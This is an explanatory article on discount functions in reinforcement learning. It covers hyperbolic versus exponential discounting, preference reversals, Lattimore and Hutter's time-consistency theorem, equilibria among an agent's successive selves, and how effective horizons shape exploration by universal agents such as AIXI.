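# General and hyperbolic discounting in reinforcement learning agents

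## Discount functions and preference reversals

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent is a program that acts, observes what follows, and learns from experience which actions bring the most reward. Rewards arrive at different times, so the designer chooses a discount function to weigh later rewards against earlier ones. It gives a weight d(t) to a reward t steps away. Most reinforcement learning uses the weights γ^t, where the constant γ (gamma), called the discount factor, usually lies between 0 and 1. Economists used this formula first, and psychologists have since found considerable evidence that people and pigeons depart from it. Some other discount functions produce an agent that makes a plan and later abandons it without having learned anything new.

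### States, rewards and returns

At each time step, the agent observes a state, picks an action, receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future, a condition called the Markov property. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go home to recharge. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. Recharging brings no immediate reward and helps only later, so whether it is worth doing depends on how much later rewards count.

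A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a stationary policy depends only on the current state, not the time step. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, first defines the agent's goal without discounting, as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards up to a final step. This works for episodic tasks, such as games, which end. In a continuing task, which has no natural end, the sum can be infinite. For example, a policy that earns 1 at every step and a policy that earns 2 both have an infinite total, so comparing totals does not show that the second is better.

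A discount function d(t) weights the reward r(t) received t steps from now. The return is the weighted sum d(0)r(0) + d(1)r(1) + d(2)r(2) + …, which is finite for bounded rewards if the weights shrink fast enough. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from following the policy from that state. With exponential weights, d(t) = γᵗ, a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. This number is also called the effective horizon, a rough measure of how far ahead rewards still matter.

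Exponential weights are also convenient because they make the return recursive, as *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows. The return is r(0) + γ(r(1) + γr(2) + …), and the part in parentheses is the return calculated from the next step. Taking averages gives the Bellman equation: the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. An agent can therefore learn long-run values from single steps, without waiting to observe the full return.

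The recursion requires a single factor γ that converts the weights at the next step into today's weights. The discount function d(t) = 1/(1+t) has no such factor. Today, the next three rewards after the present one have weights 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. One step later, the same rewards have weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Converting these back into today's weights requires multiplying them by 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, respectively.

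It is not entirely clear whether the discount factor γ belongs to the problem or to the method. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes it in the definition of the task, along with the states, actions and rewards, which makes it look like part of the goal. In practice, engineers often treat it as part of the method and adjust it until training goes well.

### Five discount functions

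The one-step ratio d(t+1)/d(t) is the most useful way to compare discount functions. It is the fraction of a reward's weight that remains after one more step of delay.

| Discounting | Weight d(t) | One-step ratio d(t+1)/d(t) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | γ^t | γ at every delay |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1+kt) | (1+kt)/(1+k+kt), which rises towards 1 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 at t = 0, then bγ^t, with b below 1 | bγ at t = 0, then γ |
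| Power | 1/(1+kt)^p | the hyperbolic ratio to the power p |
| Fixed-horizon | 1 for t below H, then 0 | 1 until t = H−2, then 0 at t = H−1 |

For hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the ratio of a reward's weight at step t + 1 to its weight at step t is 1/2 at t = 0, 2/3 at t = 1, and 10/11 at t = 9. Delaying an immediate reward by one step therefore halves its weight, while delaying a reward from step nine to step ten reduces its weight by only one eleventh. A smaller k makes the agent more farsighted. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting roughly approximates this shape by applying one extra penalty to all delayed rewards and keeping the ratio constant after the first step.

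Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, point out that the weights in hyperbolic discounting do not add up to a finite number. With k = 1 they form the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so a steady reward has infinite value. Power discounting with p above 1 avoids this problem and keeps the general shape. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, use that version in continuous time, where it also describes an agent that faces a constant risk of losing its reward but does not know how large the risk is.

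### 100 on day 30, or 110 on day 31

An agent can have 100 units of reward on day 30 or 110 on day 31. Lattimore and Hutter use these figures, in dollars, to illustrate that many people choose the 110 when both dates are a month away, but the 100 when it is available today. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.2 per day reproduces this reversal. On day 0, the 100 is worth 100/(1 + 0.2×30), or 14.3, and the 110 is worth 110/(1 + 0.2×31), or 15.3, so the agent plans to wait for the 110. On day 30, the agent takes the 100 because it is worth 100, while the 110 is worth 110/1.2, or 91.7.

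| Day of the choice | Value of 100 on day 30 | Value of 110 on day 31 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3 | 15.3 | 110 |
| 20 | 33.3 | 34.4 | 110 |
| 25 | 50.0 | 50.0 | neither |
| 28 | 71.4 | 68.8 | 100 |
| 30 | 100.0 | 91.7 | 100 |

This is a preference reversal, and its timing follows from the one-step ratio. The agent waits for the larger reward whenever the ratio exceeds 100/110, or 10/11. With k = 0.2, the ratio equals 10/11 when the smaller reward is five days away, so the preference switches on day 25. With k = 1, it would switch nine days before the smaller reward.

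No exponential function can produce this reversal. If the 100 is s days away, its value is 100γ^s and that of the 110 is 110γ^(s+1). The ratio of the second to the first is 1.1γ, which does not depend on s. An agent with γ = 0.95 prefers the 110 on both day 0 (22.4 against 21.5) and day 30 (104.5 against 100). With γ = 0.9 it prefers the 100 on both days. It is indifferent only at γ = 10/11, and then on every day.

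Quasi-hyperbolic and fixed-horizon discounting also produce preference reversals, but in opposite directions. A quasi-hyperbolic agent with b = 0.7 and γ = 0.99 prefers the 110 through day 29, because b reduces both rewards by the same factor. On day 30 the 100 is immediate, so b applies only to the 110, whose value drops to 76.2, and the agent switches to the 100. An agent with a fixed horizon of H = 10 prefers the 100 on day 21, when the 100 is nine days away and counts in full, while the 110 is ten days away and counts for nothing. On day 22 both count in full, and the agent switches to the 110. In general, an agent becomes more patient as the date approaches if the ratio of successive discount factors falls with delay, and less patient if it rises.

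### Whether the clock restarts

All these calculations measured delay from the day of the choice. Such a discount function is sliding, since it restarts at every step. An anchored discount function instead ties each weight to a fixed date. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, explained the difference with a glass of champagne on 26 September. He might give that pleasure a certain weight because the day is a certain number of weeks away, or because it is his birthday. The weight changes as the date approaches in the first case but not in the second.

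Anchoring the discount weights to day 0 removes the reversal in the example without changing the curve. Day n then always has weight 1/(1+0.2n). When day 30 arrives, the 100 still has weight 1/7 and the 110 still has weight 1/7.2, so the agent waits, as it planned to. A horizon can also either move with the agent or stay at a set time step. The fixed-horizon agent above always looks H steps ahead of its current step. Lattimore and Hutter contrast it with a fixed lifetime, under which every reward before step m counts in full and no later one counts at all. With a fixed lifetime, the agent keeps to its plans, but the designer has to know m in advance.

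With exponential weights, the distinction doesn't affect what the agent does, as the economist Paul Samuelson noticed in the 1937 paper that introduced the formula to economics. According to *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021), Samuelson mainly wanted to measure utility and used choices over time to do so. He thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that anyone maximises such a discounted sum. But he remarked that a person who always discounts from the present moment will follow exactly the spending plan they made at the beginning of the period. Strotz later showed that the exponential is the only sliding function with this property.

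### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) distinguishes three properties that arguments about reversals often conflate. Stationarity means that, at a single moment of judgement, adding the same delay to both options does not change their ranking. If an agent with stationary preferences would rather have 110 tomorrow than 100 today, it would also, today, rather have 110 on day 31 than 100 on day 30. (A stationary policy is a different concept.) Time invariance means that the agent applies the same rule whatever the date, so it chooses between a reward that day and one the next day the same way on day 30 as on day 0. Time consistency means that the agent keeps its plans, so it ranks a reward on day 30 against one on day 31 the same way on day 0 as on day 30.

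Four agents show that an agent can have one of the properties without another. Each column gives the agent's choice between 100 on the earlier date and 110 a day later.

| Agent | On day 0, for days 0 and 1 | On day 0, for days 30 and 31 | On day 30, for days 30 and 31 | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 110 | 110 | 110 | all three |
| Sliding hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 100 | 110 | 100 | time invariance |
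| Anchored hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 100 | 110 | 110 | time consistency |
| Exponential, γ falls from 0.95 to 0.85 by day 30 | 110 | 110 | 100 | stationarity |

Stationarity means that the first two columns are equal, time invariance that the first and last are equal, and time consistency that the last two are equal. If any two of these equations hold, so does the third, so no agent can lack exactly one of the properties. Halevy proves this by applying the same argument to every pair of payments and dates.

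A questionnaire given on a single day therefore cannot show that anyone breaks plans. Someone who picks 100 today over 110 tomorrow, and in the same sitting picks 110 on day 31 over 100 on day 30, has violated stationarity. Inferring that they will later change their mind requires assuming time invariance, which many studies have done without mentioning it. It is also not obvious that stationarity is worth having for its own sake. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a person with preferences about having wine on day 10 in particular. These preferences violate stationarity, but the person and their later self agree about whether day 10 is better with wine, and it is hard to see what is wrong with these preferences.

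### Naive, committed and sophisticated agents

A discount function alone does not determine an agent's behaviour if the agent will later rank its choices differently than it does now. The designer must also decide how the agent handles this disagreement, and Strotz described the main options for people.

A naive agent works out the best plan at every step and takes only its first action. In the example, it spends thirty days intending to wait, then takes the 100. Strotz called people who behave this way spendthrifts. The loss can be much larger than the 10 units in this example. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent with a fixed horizon of two steps that can cash in at any time, for 1/2 immediately, 2/3 a step later, 3/4 after that, and so on. At every step the next payment is larger and lies within the horizon, so the agent postpones forever and its total reward is zero. An exponential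 agent with γ = 0.9 would value the first four payments at 0.5, 0.9×2/3 = 0.6, 0.81×3/4 = 0.61 and 0.729×4/5 = 0.58, so it would wait two steps and take the 3/4.

A committed agent holds to its first plan and collects the 110. People need some device to keep them committed, such as a savings plan that penalises withdrawals or the ropes that held Ulysses, in the passage Strotz quotes at the start of his paper. Strotz took his own salary in twelve instalments, although taking it in nine would have earned him interest. A program's designer can simply stop it from replanning, but the program then follows its old ranking even when the new one differs.

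A sophisticated agent foresees what its later selves will choose and picks the best plan among those they will carry out. In the example so far, this foresight gains it nothing, because it knows on day 0 that it will take the 100 on day 30 but has no way to prevent it. Suppose both agents can now give up half a unit of reward on day 0 for a lock that forces them to wait for the 110. The naive agent declines because it expects to wait anyway. The sophisticated agent accepts because the lock gives it 15.3 − 0.5 = 14.8, compared with 14.3 otherwise.

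### The evidence from people and animals

Experiments found preference reversals in pigeons in the 1970s and 1980s, and in people in the 1990s. The psychiatrist George Ainslie, who did some of the pigeon work, writes that scores of experiments have reported the pattern. The usual explanation is hyperbolic discounting. If the discount function is sliding, meaning that delays are always measured from the present, this explanation implies a claim about what people do when a reward's date arrives.

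Halevy tested that claim by having first-year students at the University of British Columbia choose between $100 and a slightly different sum a week later, with the $100 due either at once or in four weeks. Four weeks later, the students made the immediate choice again. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 56 were time consistent, and 15 of those had preferences that were not stationary. Of the 61 who were not time consistent, 25 had stationary preferences on the first day but chose differently four weeks later. Only 12 showed time invariance without stationarity, the combination that a sliding hyperbolic function produces, and just 3 of those leaned towards the immediate payment. Some of the variation over time may reflect students' need for cash, since only 4 of the 25 students who took every immediate payment in at least one sitting had time-invariant choices.

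A second doubt is about where reversals occur. In *In Search of the Preference Reversal Zone* (2022), Glautier and colleagues tried to predict them for each participant. They estimated how steeply each person discounted hypothetical sums of £820 and £1,000, then wrote pairs of questions on which that person's discount curve implied a reversal. Of the 107 people who remained after screening, very few reversed, and the great majority chose the smaller sum both times. The delays in the test averaged 54 months, compared with about 4 months in the questions used to estimate the curves, so reversals may well occur at shorter delays than either the hyperbolic or the exponential model implied.

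The same study shows why a reversal in a person does not by itself rule out exponential discounting. People tend to discount small sums faster than large ones, and the researchers gave each sum its own rate. Suppose the 100 in the example loses 12% of its value per day and the 110 loses 10%. They are worth 2.2 and 4.2 on day 0 but 100 and 99 on day 30, so the preference reverses although both curves are exponential. A standard reinforcement learning agent applies one discount function to every reward, so different rates for different sums cannot explain a reversal in its preferences.

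## Which discount functions keep an agent to its plan

A single reversal shows that a discount function can make an agent abandon its plans, but showing that a function never does so takes a proof that covers every environment. Lattimore and Hutter's *General Time Consistent Discounting* (2013) extends their 2011 paper to give such a proof. It applies to sliding functions, anchored functions and any other way an agent's weights might change as it ages.

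### Histories and discount vectors

In their setting, the agent chooses actions based on its whole history of actions, rewards and observations, rather than on a state. A policy gives an action for every possible history. The numbers of actions and observations are finite, and every reward lies between 0 and 1. A reward can depend on what came before, as in one of their examples, where a diner prefers pizza to Chinese food but dislikes eating the same thing two evenings in a row.

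The agent at step k has its own discount vector d^k, where d^k(t) is the weight it gives to a reward at step t. The number in parentheses is now the time step of the reward rather than the delay until it arrives. To value a policy, the agent multiplies the expected reward at each step from k onwards by its weight and adds the products.

Discounting is time consistent if, in every environment and for any two steps, the policies that are optimal under one step's discount vector are also optimal under the other's. The comparison covers only future steps. A policy already specifies what to do after each possible history, so an agent can act on what it learns without changing its plan.

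### The theorem and its proof

By the theorem, discounting is time consistent exactly when each d^k is a positive multiple of d^1 from step k on. That is, for each k there is a number α_k > 0 such that d^k(t) = α_k d^1(t) for all t ≥ k. The table shows this test applied to the first two vectors of five agents.

| Discounting | d^1, steps 1 to 4 | d^2, steps 2 to 4 | d^2 divided by d^1 |
|---|---|---|---|
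| Sliding exponential, γ = 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 1, 1/2, 1/4 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Sliding hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 2, 3/2, 4/3 |
| Anchored hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Sliding horizon of two steps | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, then no ratio |
| Fixed lifetime of three steps | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, both zero |

One direction of the proof is short. If d^k is a positive multiple of d^1, then switching from d^1 to d^k multiplies the value of every policy by the same factor, so the best policies stay the same.

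For the other direction, suppose that d^k is not a multiple of d^1. The proof constructs an environment in which the agent changes its plan. At step k the agent chooses between a reward of r at step t₁ and a reward of 1 at a later step t₂, and it receives no other reward.

If one vector gives a step zero weight and the other does not, they lead to different preferences when the agent can choose between a reward at that step and no reward. The agent is indifferent under the first vector but prefers the reward under the second, so the two sets of best policies differ.

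Otherwise, the ratio of the weights at some two steps t₁ and t₂ differs between d^1 and d^k. Under d^1, the agent prefers a reward of r at t₁ to a reward of 1 at t₂ if r is greater than d^1(t₂)/d^1(t₁). Under d^k, the threshold is d^k(t₂)/d^k(t₁). Setting r halfway between these two ratios makes the agent prefer one reward at step 1 and the other at step k, which contradicts time consistency. If r is above 1, dividing both rewards by r brings them back into the allowed range.

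For example, on day 0 the sliding hyperbolic agent with k = 0.2 gives days 30 and 31 weights of 1/7 and 1/7.2, so the ratio of the later weight to the earlier one is 0.972. On day 30 the weights are 1 and 1/1.2, and the ratio is 0.833. A reward of r = 0.903 is halfway between these ratios. On day 0 the agent prefers 1 on day 31 to 0.903 on day 30, because 1/7.2 = 0.139 is more than 0.903/7 = 0.129. On day 30 it takes the 0.903, because the reward of 1 on day 31 is then worth only 0.833. The earlier choice between 100 and 110 caused a reversal because 100/110, or 0.909, also lies between the two ratios.

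### Why a sliding function has to be exponential

Strotz's result follows from the theorem. A sliding function gives the weight d(s) to any reward s steps away, whatever the agent's age. A reward s + 1 steps away today will be s steps away tomorrow, so its weight is d(s+1) today and d(s) tomorrow. By the theorem, tomorrow's weights must all be the same multiple α of today's, so d(s) = αd(s+1) for every s. Each extra step of delay therefore multiplies the weight by γ = 1/α, which is exponential discounting.

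An agent with γ = 1 does not discount, and it passes the test wherever a best policy exists. An agent with γ = 0 cares only about the present step. It fails the test, but only because it is indifferent today between actions that it will not be indifferent between tomorrow.

Strotz showed that, in continuous time, the weights must fall at a constant proportional rate for an agent to keep to its plan. In his example, a person who decides in 1956 how to divide their spending between 1957 and 1958 will confirm that decision in 1957 only if the relative importance of the two years is still the same.

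Among discount functions that depend only on delay, only exponential discounting is consistent. People often leave out the restriction when they summarise the theorem. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), a paper on inferring what an agent wants from what it does, also omits it. Without the restriction, a designer can choose any list of weights, one for each time step, and have the agent use that list throughout. By the theorem, every consistent agent behaves like one built this way. The fixed lifetime is one example. Another is a weight of 1/t^p for step t, with p above 1, under which the agent looks further ahead as it ages.

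The theorem also explains why the agent in the previous section whose γ fell from 0.95 to 0.85 changed its plan, even though it discounted exponentially every day. Exponential discount vectors with different values of γ are not multiples of each other.

One drawback of anchoring is that the agent's choices depend on its age. An anchored hyperbolic agent with k = 0.2 that started on day 0 waits on day 30 for the 110. An identical agent started on day 30 faces the same choice that day but takes the 100. Restarting the first agent would also restart its discounting from time zero, unless the designer saved its clock.

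In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, the philosopher Craig Callender (2021) reconstructs the best argument against this kind of dependence on age. The argument assumes that a date is not in itself a reason to value something more or less, so an agent should apply the same rule whenever it chooses. Adding time consistency then leads to exponential discounting. Callender rejects the argument, partly because a date usually stands for something else that does matter. For example, a person's age helps predict how many years they have left. A program with a known shutdown date has the same reason to use anchored weights.

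### Waiting for a larger payment

The agent in the previous section that postponed forever could collect only one payment, worth t/(t+1) if it collected at step t. Its two-step horizon always included the next, larger payment, so it kept waiting and never collected anything.

For an exponential agent, waiting one more step is worthwhile if γ(t+1)/(t+2) > t/(t+1). This rearranges to (t+1)² < 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 10, so the agent collects at step 3. With γ = 0.999, it collects at step 31. The condition does not depend on when the agent makes the calculation, so the agent keeps to its plan.

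With γ = 1, the condition holds at every step, and no policy is best, because collecting one step later always yields more reward. Lattimore and Hutter exclude such cases by assuming that the most weighted reward any policy can expect after step t shrinks to zero as t grows. This is true in every environment if the weights have a finite sum, because rewards are at most 1 and the sum of the remaining weights shrinks to zero.

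Hyperbolic weights do not have a finite sum, so for them the assumption restricts the environment. It rules out a steady reward of 1 per step but allows the waiting problem, where the agent collects a single reward whose weight shrinks with delay. The theorem's proof still holds because it uses only environments in which the agent receives at most one reward.

In the 2011 version, Lattimore and Hutter required the remaining value to shrink to zero for each policy separately. This does not guarantee that a best policy exists. The undiscounted waiting problem meets the condition, because any policy either collects at some step and gains nothing afterwards or never collects, but the problem has no best policy. The later version therefore requires the remaining value to shrink to zero for all policies together.

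### Rounding errors and cut-off search

Computers store discount weights with limited precision, and many planning programs look only a fixed number of steps ahead. A designer who wants consistent discounting may therefore end up with discount vectors that are not exact multiples of each other. Lattimore and Hutter give an upper limit on the resulting regret, which is how much worse the agent's actual behaviour is than its first plan, judged by the weights it had at step 1.

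The distance between two successive discount vectors is the sum of the absolute differences between their weights, starting from the later vector's step. If the rewards from step t onward are worth at most ε by the first vector, whatever the agent does, then the regret is at most ε plus the sum of these distances up to step t.

The proof changes the weights one step at a time:

1. Take the gap in value between the first plan and the actual behaviour, measured with d^1.
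2. Measure the same gap with d^2 instead. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, this changes the gap by at most the distance between d^1 and d^2.
3. Replace the first plan with the plan made at step 2. By d^2 the new plan is at least as good, so the gap cannot shrink, and an upper limit on the new gap also covers the old one.
4. Repeat with d^3 and so on up to step t. By then the plan and the actual behaviour differ only from step t on, where the difference is worth at most ε to the first vector.

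The bound depends on how the designer scales the vectors. Sliding exponential weights restart from 1 at every step, so successive vectors are a distance of 1 apart even though the regret is zero. Rescaling each vector so that step t always has weight γ^t reduces these distances to zero.

Rounding errors are harmless. Suppose γ is 0.99 and every weight is wrong by up to one part in ten million, with different errors at each step. Adding up the distances gives a regret of at most 0.002, while the return can be as high as 99.

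Cut-off search needs more caution because an agent that looks N steps ahead gives all later rewards zero weight. Each step forward brings one new reward into view, and the distance between the discount vectors before and after the step is that reward's weight. The regret is therefore at most the total weight of steps N+1 to 2N. With γ = 0.9, this is 2.0 for N = 10 and 0.05 for N = 50, compared with maximum returns of 5.9 and 9.0. In the waiting problem, each new reward has a weight of 1, so the bound is 2, and the actual loss is 2/3.

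In general, the bound cannot be much improved. The proof uses an agent that ignores the reward at its present step and gives full weight to later rewards up to a deadline. The agent walks along a corridor with an exit at every step. Each exit leads to a steady reward of nearly 1 per step, with slightly more at later exits. Since the agent ignores the present reward, it always prefers to walk on and take the next exit, and it is still walking when the deadline passes. If it misses ten steps of reward at 0.99 each, it loses 9.9, while the bound is 10.02. Successive discount vectors are far apart here, so the example does not change the conclusion about rounding errors.

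### Equilibria among successive selves

A sophisticated agent takes its later choices into account. Lattimore and Hutter model this as a game with a separate player for each step, who chooses that step's action using that step's discount vector. A policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, after every history, no player would gain by changing only its own action.

In their example, the agent can take a reward of 4 at step 1 and nothing afterwards, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 at step 2 and stop, or take 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3. The first discount vector, used at step 1, weights the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. Taking the 4 is then worth 8, continuing and stopping at step 2 is worth 5, and continuing to step 3 is worth 9. The second vector, used at step 2, weights steps 2 and 3 by 3 and 1, so the agent now prefers the immediate 3, worth 9, to 1 followed by 3, worth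 6. Measured by the first vector, an agent committed to its plan gets 9, and a naive agent aims for 9 but gets 5. A sophisticated agent foresees the switch, takes the 4 at step 1 and gets 8.

This method works backwards from the last step, and an endless task has no last step. Lattimore and Hutter therefore set all rewards after some step to zero, solve the shortened game backwards, and repeat with later and later cut-offs. Some sequence of these solutions settles on a single policy, meaning the actions at each step eventually stop changing. Because very late rewards hardly matter, that policy is an equilibrium of the full game, so at least one equilibrium always exists in their setting.

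There may be more than one equilibrium, however. The waiting problem with a two-step horizon has two. In one, the agent would collect at every odd step and wait at every even step, so it gets 1/2 at step 1. In the other, it would collect only at even steps, so it gets 2/3 at step 2. A player whose turn it is to collect does so because, if it waited, the next player would wait too, and the payment would fall beyond the first player's horizon.

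Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first player can choose between the equilibria by moving first, and that it would choose the one that gives 2/3. But if the player at step 2 could also choose, it would switch to the odd-step equilibrium to get 3/4 at step 3, and the agent would again postpone endlessly. Lattimore and Hutter see the lack of a good rule for choosing an equilibrium as another reason to use consistent discounting.

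The equilibrium in their example is deterministic, but the players need to know which step they are at. Suppose an agent with a two-step horizon has the same choice at every step. It can either take a reward of 1 and end the task, or take 1/4 and continue. If it always ends the task, it would gain by continuing once, since 1/4 + 1 is more than 1. If it always continues, it would gain by ending the task, since 1 is more than 1/4 + 1/4. So neither fixed action is an equilibrium, but alternating between the two is, and so is ending the task with probability 2/3 at each step.

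In *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, Cao and Wang (2026) allow random choices of this kind and prove that equilibria exist for a much wider class of problems, including some with unlimited rewards. They first add a small bonus for randomness and then let it shrink to zero. With the bonus in place and strong enough discounting, the equilibrium is unique, and a method that repeatedly improves the policy converges to it. With weak discounting, the same method can switch between two policies forever.

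Finding an equilibrium can also be hard. Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, studied agents whose discount factor changes over time and approaches a limit. For these agents, deciding whether some equilibrium begins with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. With a constant discount factor, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the best policy.

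### How much to require

The theorem assumes that an agent values a course of events by adding up weighted rewards. Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, argues that this kind of assumption is easy to overlook. In his example, a person who does not want wine two days in a row may seem to change their mind about having wine on a given day, when they have only taken into account whether they had some the day before. The history-based setting handles this case because the reward for wine can depend on what the person drank the day before, and the theorem then restricts only the weights.

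The theorem also assumes that the rewards stay the same, though it allows for new information. Callender points out that people's tastes and values change, and that a person who buys an orange car because they wanted one ten years ago seems strange rather than rational. This is a fair objection to demanding that people always stick to old plans, but it doesn't affect the theorem.

The most debatable requirement is that the agent keep to its plans in every environment, because an inconsistent agent may never meet a situation that makes it change its mind. In the waiting problem, for example, a sliding hyperbolic agent with k = 0.2 values the first three payments at 0.50, 0.56 and 0.54, so it plans to collect at step 2. At step 2 it values collecting at 0.67 and waiting at 0.63, so it collects as planned. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives conditions under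 which a consumer with changing tastes makes the same plan whether naive or sophisticated, and never revises it.

Callender makes a similar point with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.24, which are almost exponential. If the function is sliding, the agent reverses its choice between a reward one step away and another two steps away only when the earlier reward is between 48% and 50% of the later one. To exploit the agent, someone would have to know this and offer it such a choice.

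The objection is stronger for an agent with one known task than for an agent that will work in unexamined environments. When the task is known, the designer can check it directly. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth, which is inconsistent in theory but seldom harms their play, presumably because few games reward endless postponement. When the environments are unexamined, the designer can either use consistent weights or rely on the regret bound, which holds in every environment but is useful only when successive discount vectors are close.

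## How the discount function affects what universal agents can learn

An agent with consistent weights keeps to its plans, but the plans may be poor if it has too little information about its environment. Learning usually means giving up some reward now for more later, so how much an agent learns depends on how it weighs later rewards. The most general results concern universal agents, which initially assume only that some computer program could generate their environment.

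### AIXI

The best-known universal agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It considers every computable environment and gives each a prior weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight. After each step, AIXI uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the environments that best predicted what it observed. It then takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward, averaged over the environments by weight.

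No computer can run AIXI, so it serves as a theoretical standard. One formal measure of intelligence is an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes how AIXI sets the upper limit of this measure.

AIXI's discount function usually measures time from the start of the agent's life, and d(t) is again the weight of the reward at time step t. The weights must have a finite sum, which guarantees that a best policy exists. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends this guarantee to many goals other than reward.

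### The effective horizon

The sum of the remaining weights, Γ_t = d(t) + d(t+1) + …, is called the normaliser. Dividing by it keeps values comparable as the agent ages, so that a steady reward of 1 always has a value of 1. The value V_t at step t then follows a Bellman equation:

V_t = (d(t)/Γ_t) × r(t) + (Γ_{t+1}/Γ_t) × (expected V_{t+1})

With exponential weights, the factors on the present reward and the future value are 1−γ and γ at every step. With the quadratic weights d(t) = 1/(t(t+1)), they are 1/(t+1) and t/(t+1), so the agent gives the present reward less weight as the agent ages.

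Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, defines the effective horizon as the smallest h for which Γ_{t+h} is at most half of Γ_t, where Γ_t is the total discount weight from step t onward. For γ = 0.99, this requires 0.99^h ≤ 1/2, so the horizon is 69 steps at every age. (The rougher measure 1/(1−γ) gives 100 steps, which hold 63% of the weight.) Each quadratic weight 1/(t(t+1)) equals 1/t − 1/(t+1), so all but the first term of the sum cancel and Γ_t = 1/t. The effective horizon at step t is therefore t steps. The weights 1/t² behave almost identically.

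| Weight d(t) | Γ_t | Effective horizon | At step 100 | At step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99^t | 100 × 0.99^t | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| 1/(t(t+1)) | 1/t | t | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1/t^1.5 | about 2/√t | about 3t | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1/(t ln² t) | about 1/ln t | about t² | 10,000 | 100 million |

All four agents keep to their plans, unlike an exponential agent that looked further ahead by raising γ as it aged.

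### Why a growing horizon matters

Hutter points out that every fixed horizon is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. A fixed horizon also limits which experiments are worth running.

Suppose an agent can always take a safe action that gives a reward of 1/2. It can also try an unknown action. The agent assigns probability q to this action always giving a reward of 1 and probability 1 − q to it always giving 0, so one trial reveals which is true. Let w = d(t)/Γ_t be the present reward's share of the remaining discount weight. A trial is better than never trying when q > w/(1+w).

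With γ = 0.99, w is always 0.01, so q must exceed about 1%. An agent with q = 0.1% therefore never tries the action. With quadratic weights, w is 1/(t+1) and the threshold is 1/(t+2), so a trial becomes worthwhile for the same agent at step 999. Its best plan, however, is to wait until about step 2,000, when losing one reward matters even less.

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with unknown payoffs. A Bayesian agent with any fixed discount factor γ below 1 can settle on a worse action for good. Hutter's earlier work showed that quadratic discount weights avoid this, both in bandit problems and in a wider class of tasks where the agent can recover from its mistakes.

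### When discounted value matches average reward

Hutter also compares an agent's average reward over its life so far with the discounted value of its future rewards. If both converge as the agent ages, they converge to the same limit. This holds for any bounded sequence of rewards and any discount weights that never increase and have a finite sum. But Hutter uses three reward sequences to show that one can converge while the other keeps fluctuating.

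| Rewards | Average reward | Value, γ = 0.99 | Value, 1/(t(t+1)) | Value, 1/(t ln² t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1/2 | alternates between 0.503 and 0.497 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of ones and zeros of length 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1/2 | swings between 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 4, 8, … | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | swings between 0 and 1 | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 |

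In the second sequence, the runs are about 100 steps long by step 5,000, and the exponential agent's value is about 0.73 at the start of a run of ones and 0.27 at the start of a run of zeros. These values approach 1 and 0 as the runs grow, because each new run takes up more of the remaining weight. The quadratic agent's horizon at step 5,000 covers about 41 runs, so the ones and zeros nearly balance out.

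The proof treats any decreasing sequence of weights as a sum of flat layers, each giving equal weight to every step up to some cut-off. This expresses the discounted value in terms of ordinary averages. If those averages are all within ε of their limit, the discounted value is within about (1 + 2t·d(t)/Γ_t)ε of that limit. For quadratic weights, the multiplier on ε stays below 3. For geometric discounting with γ = 0.99, it grows with t and reaches 201 at step 10,000, so the bound becomes too loose to be useful.

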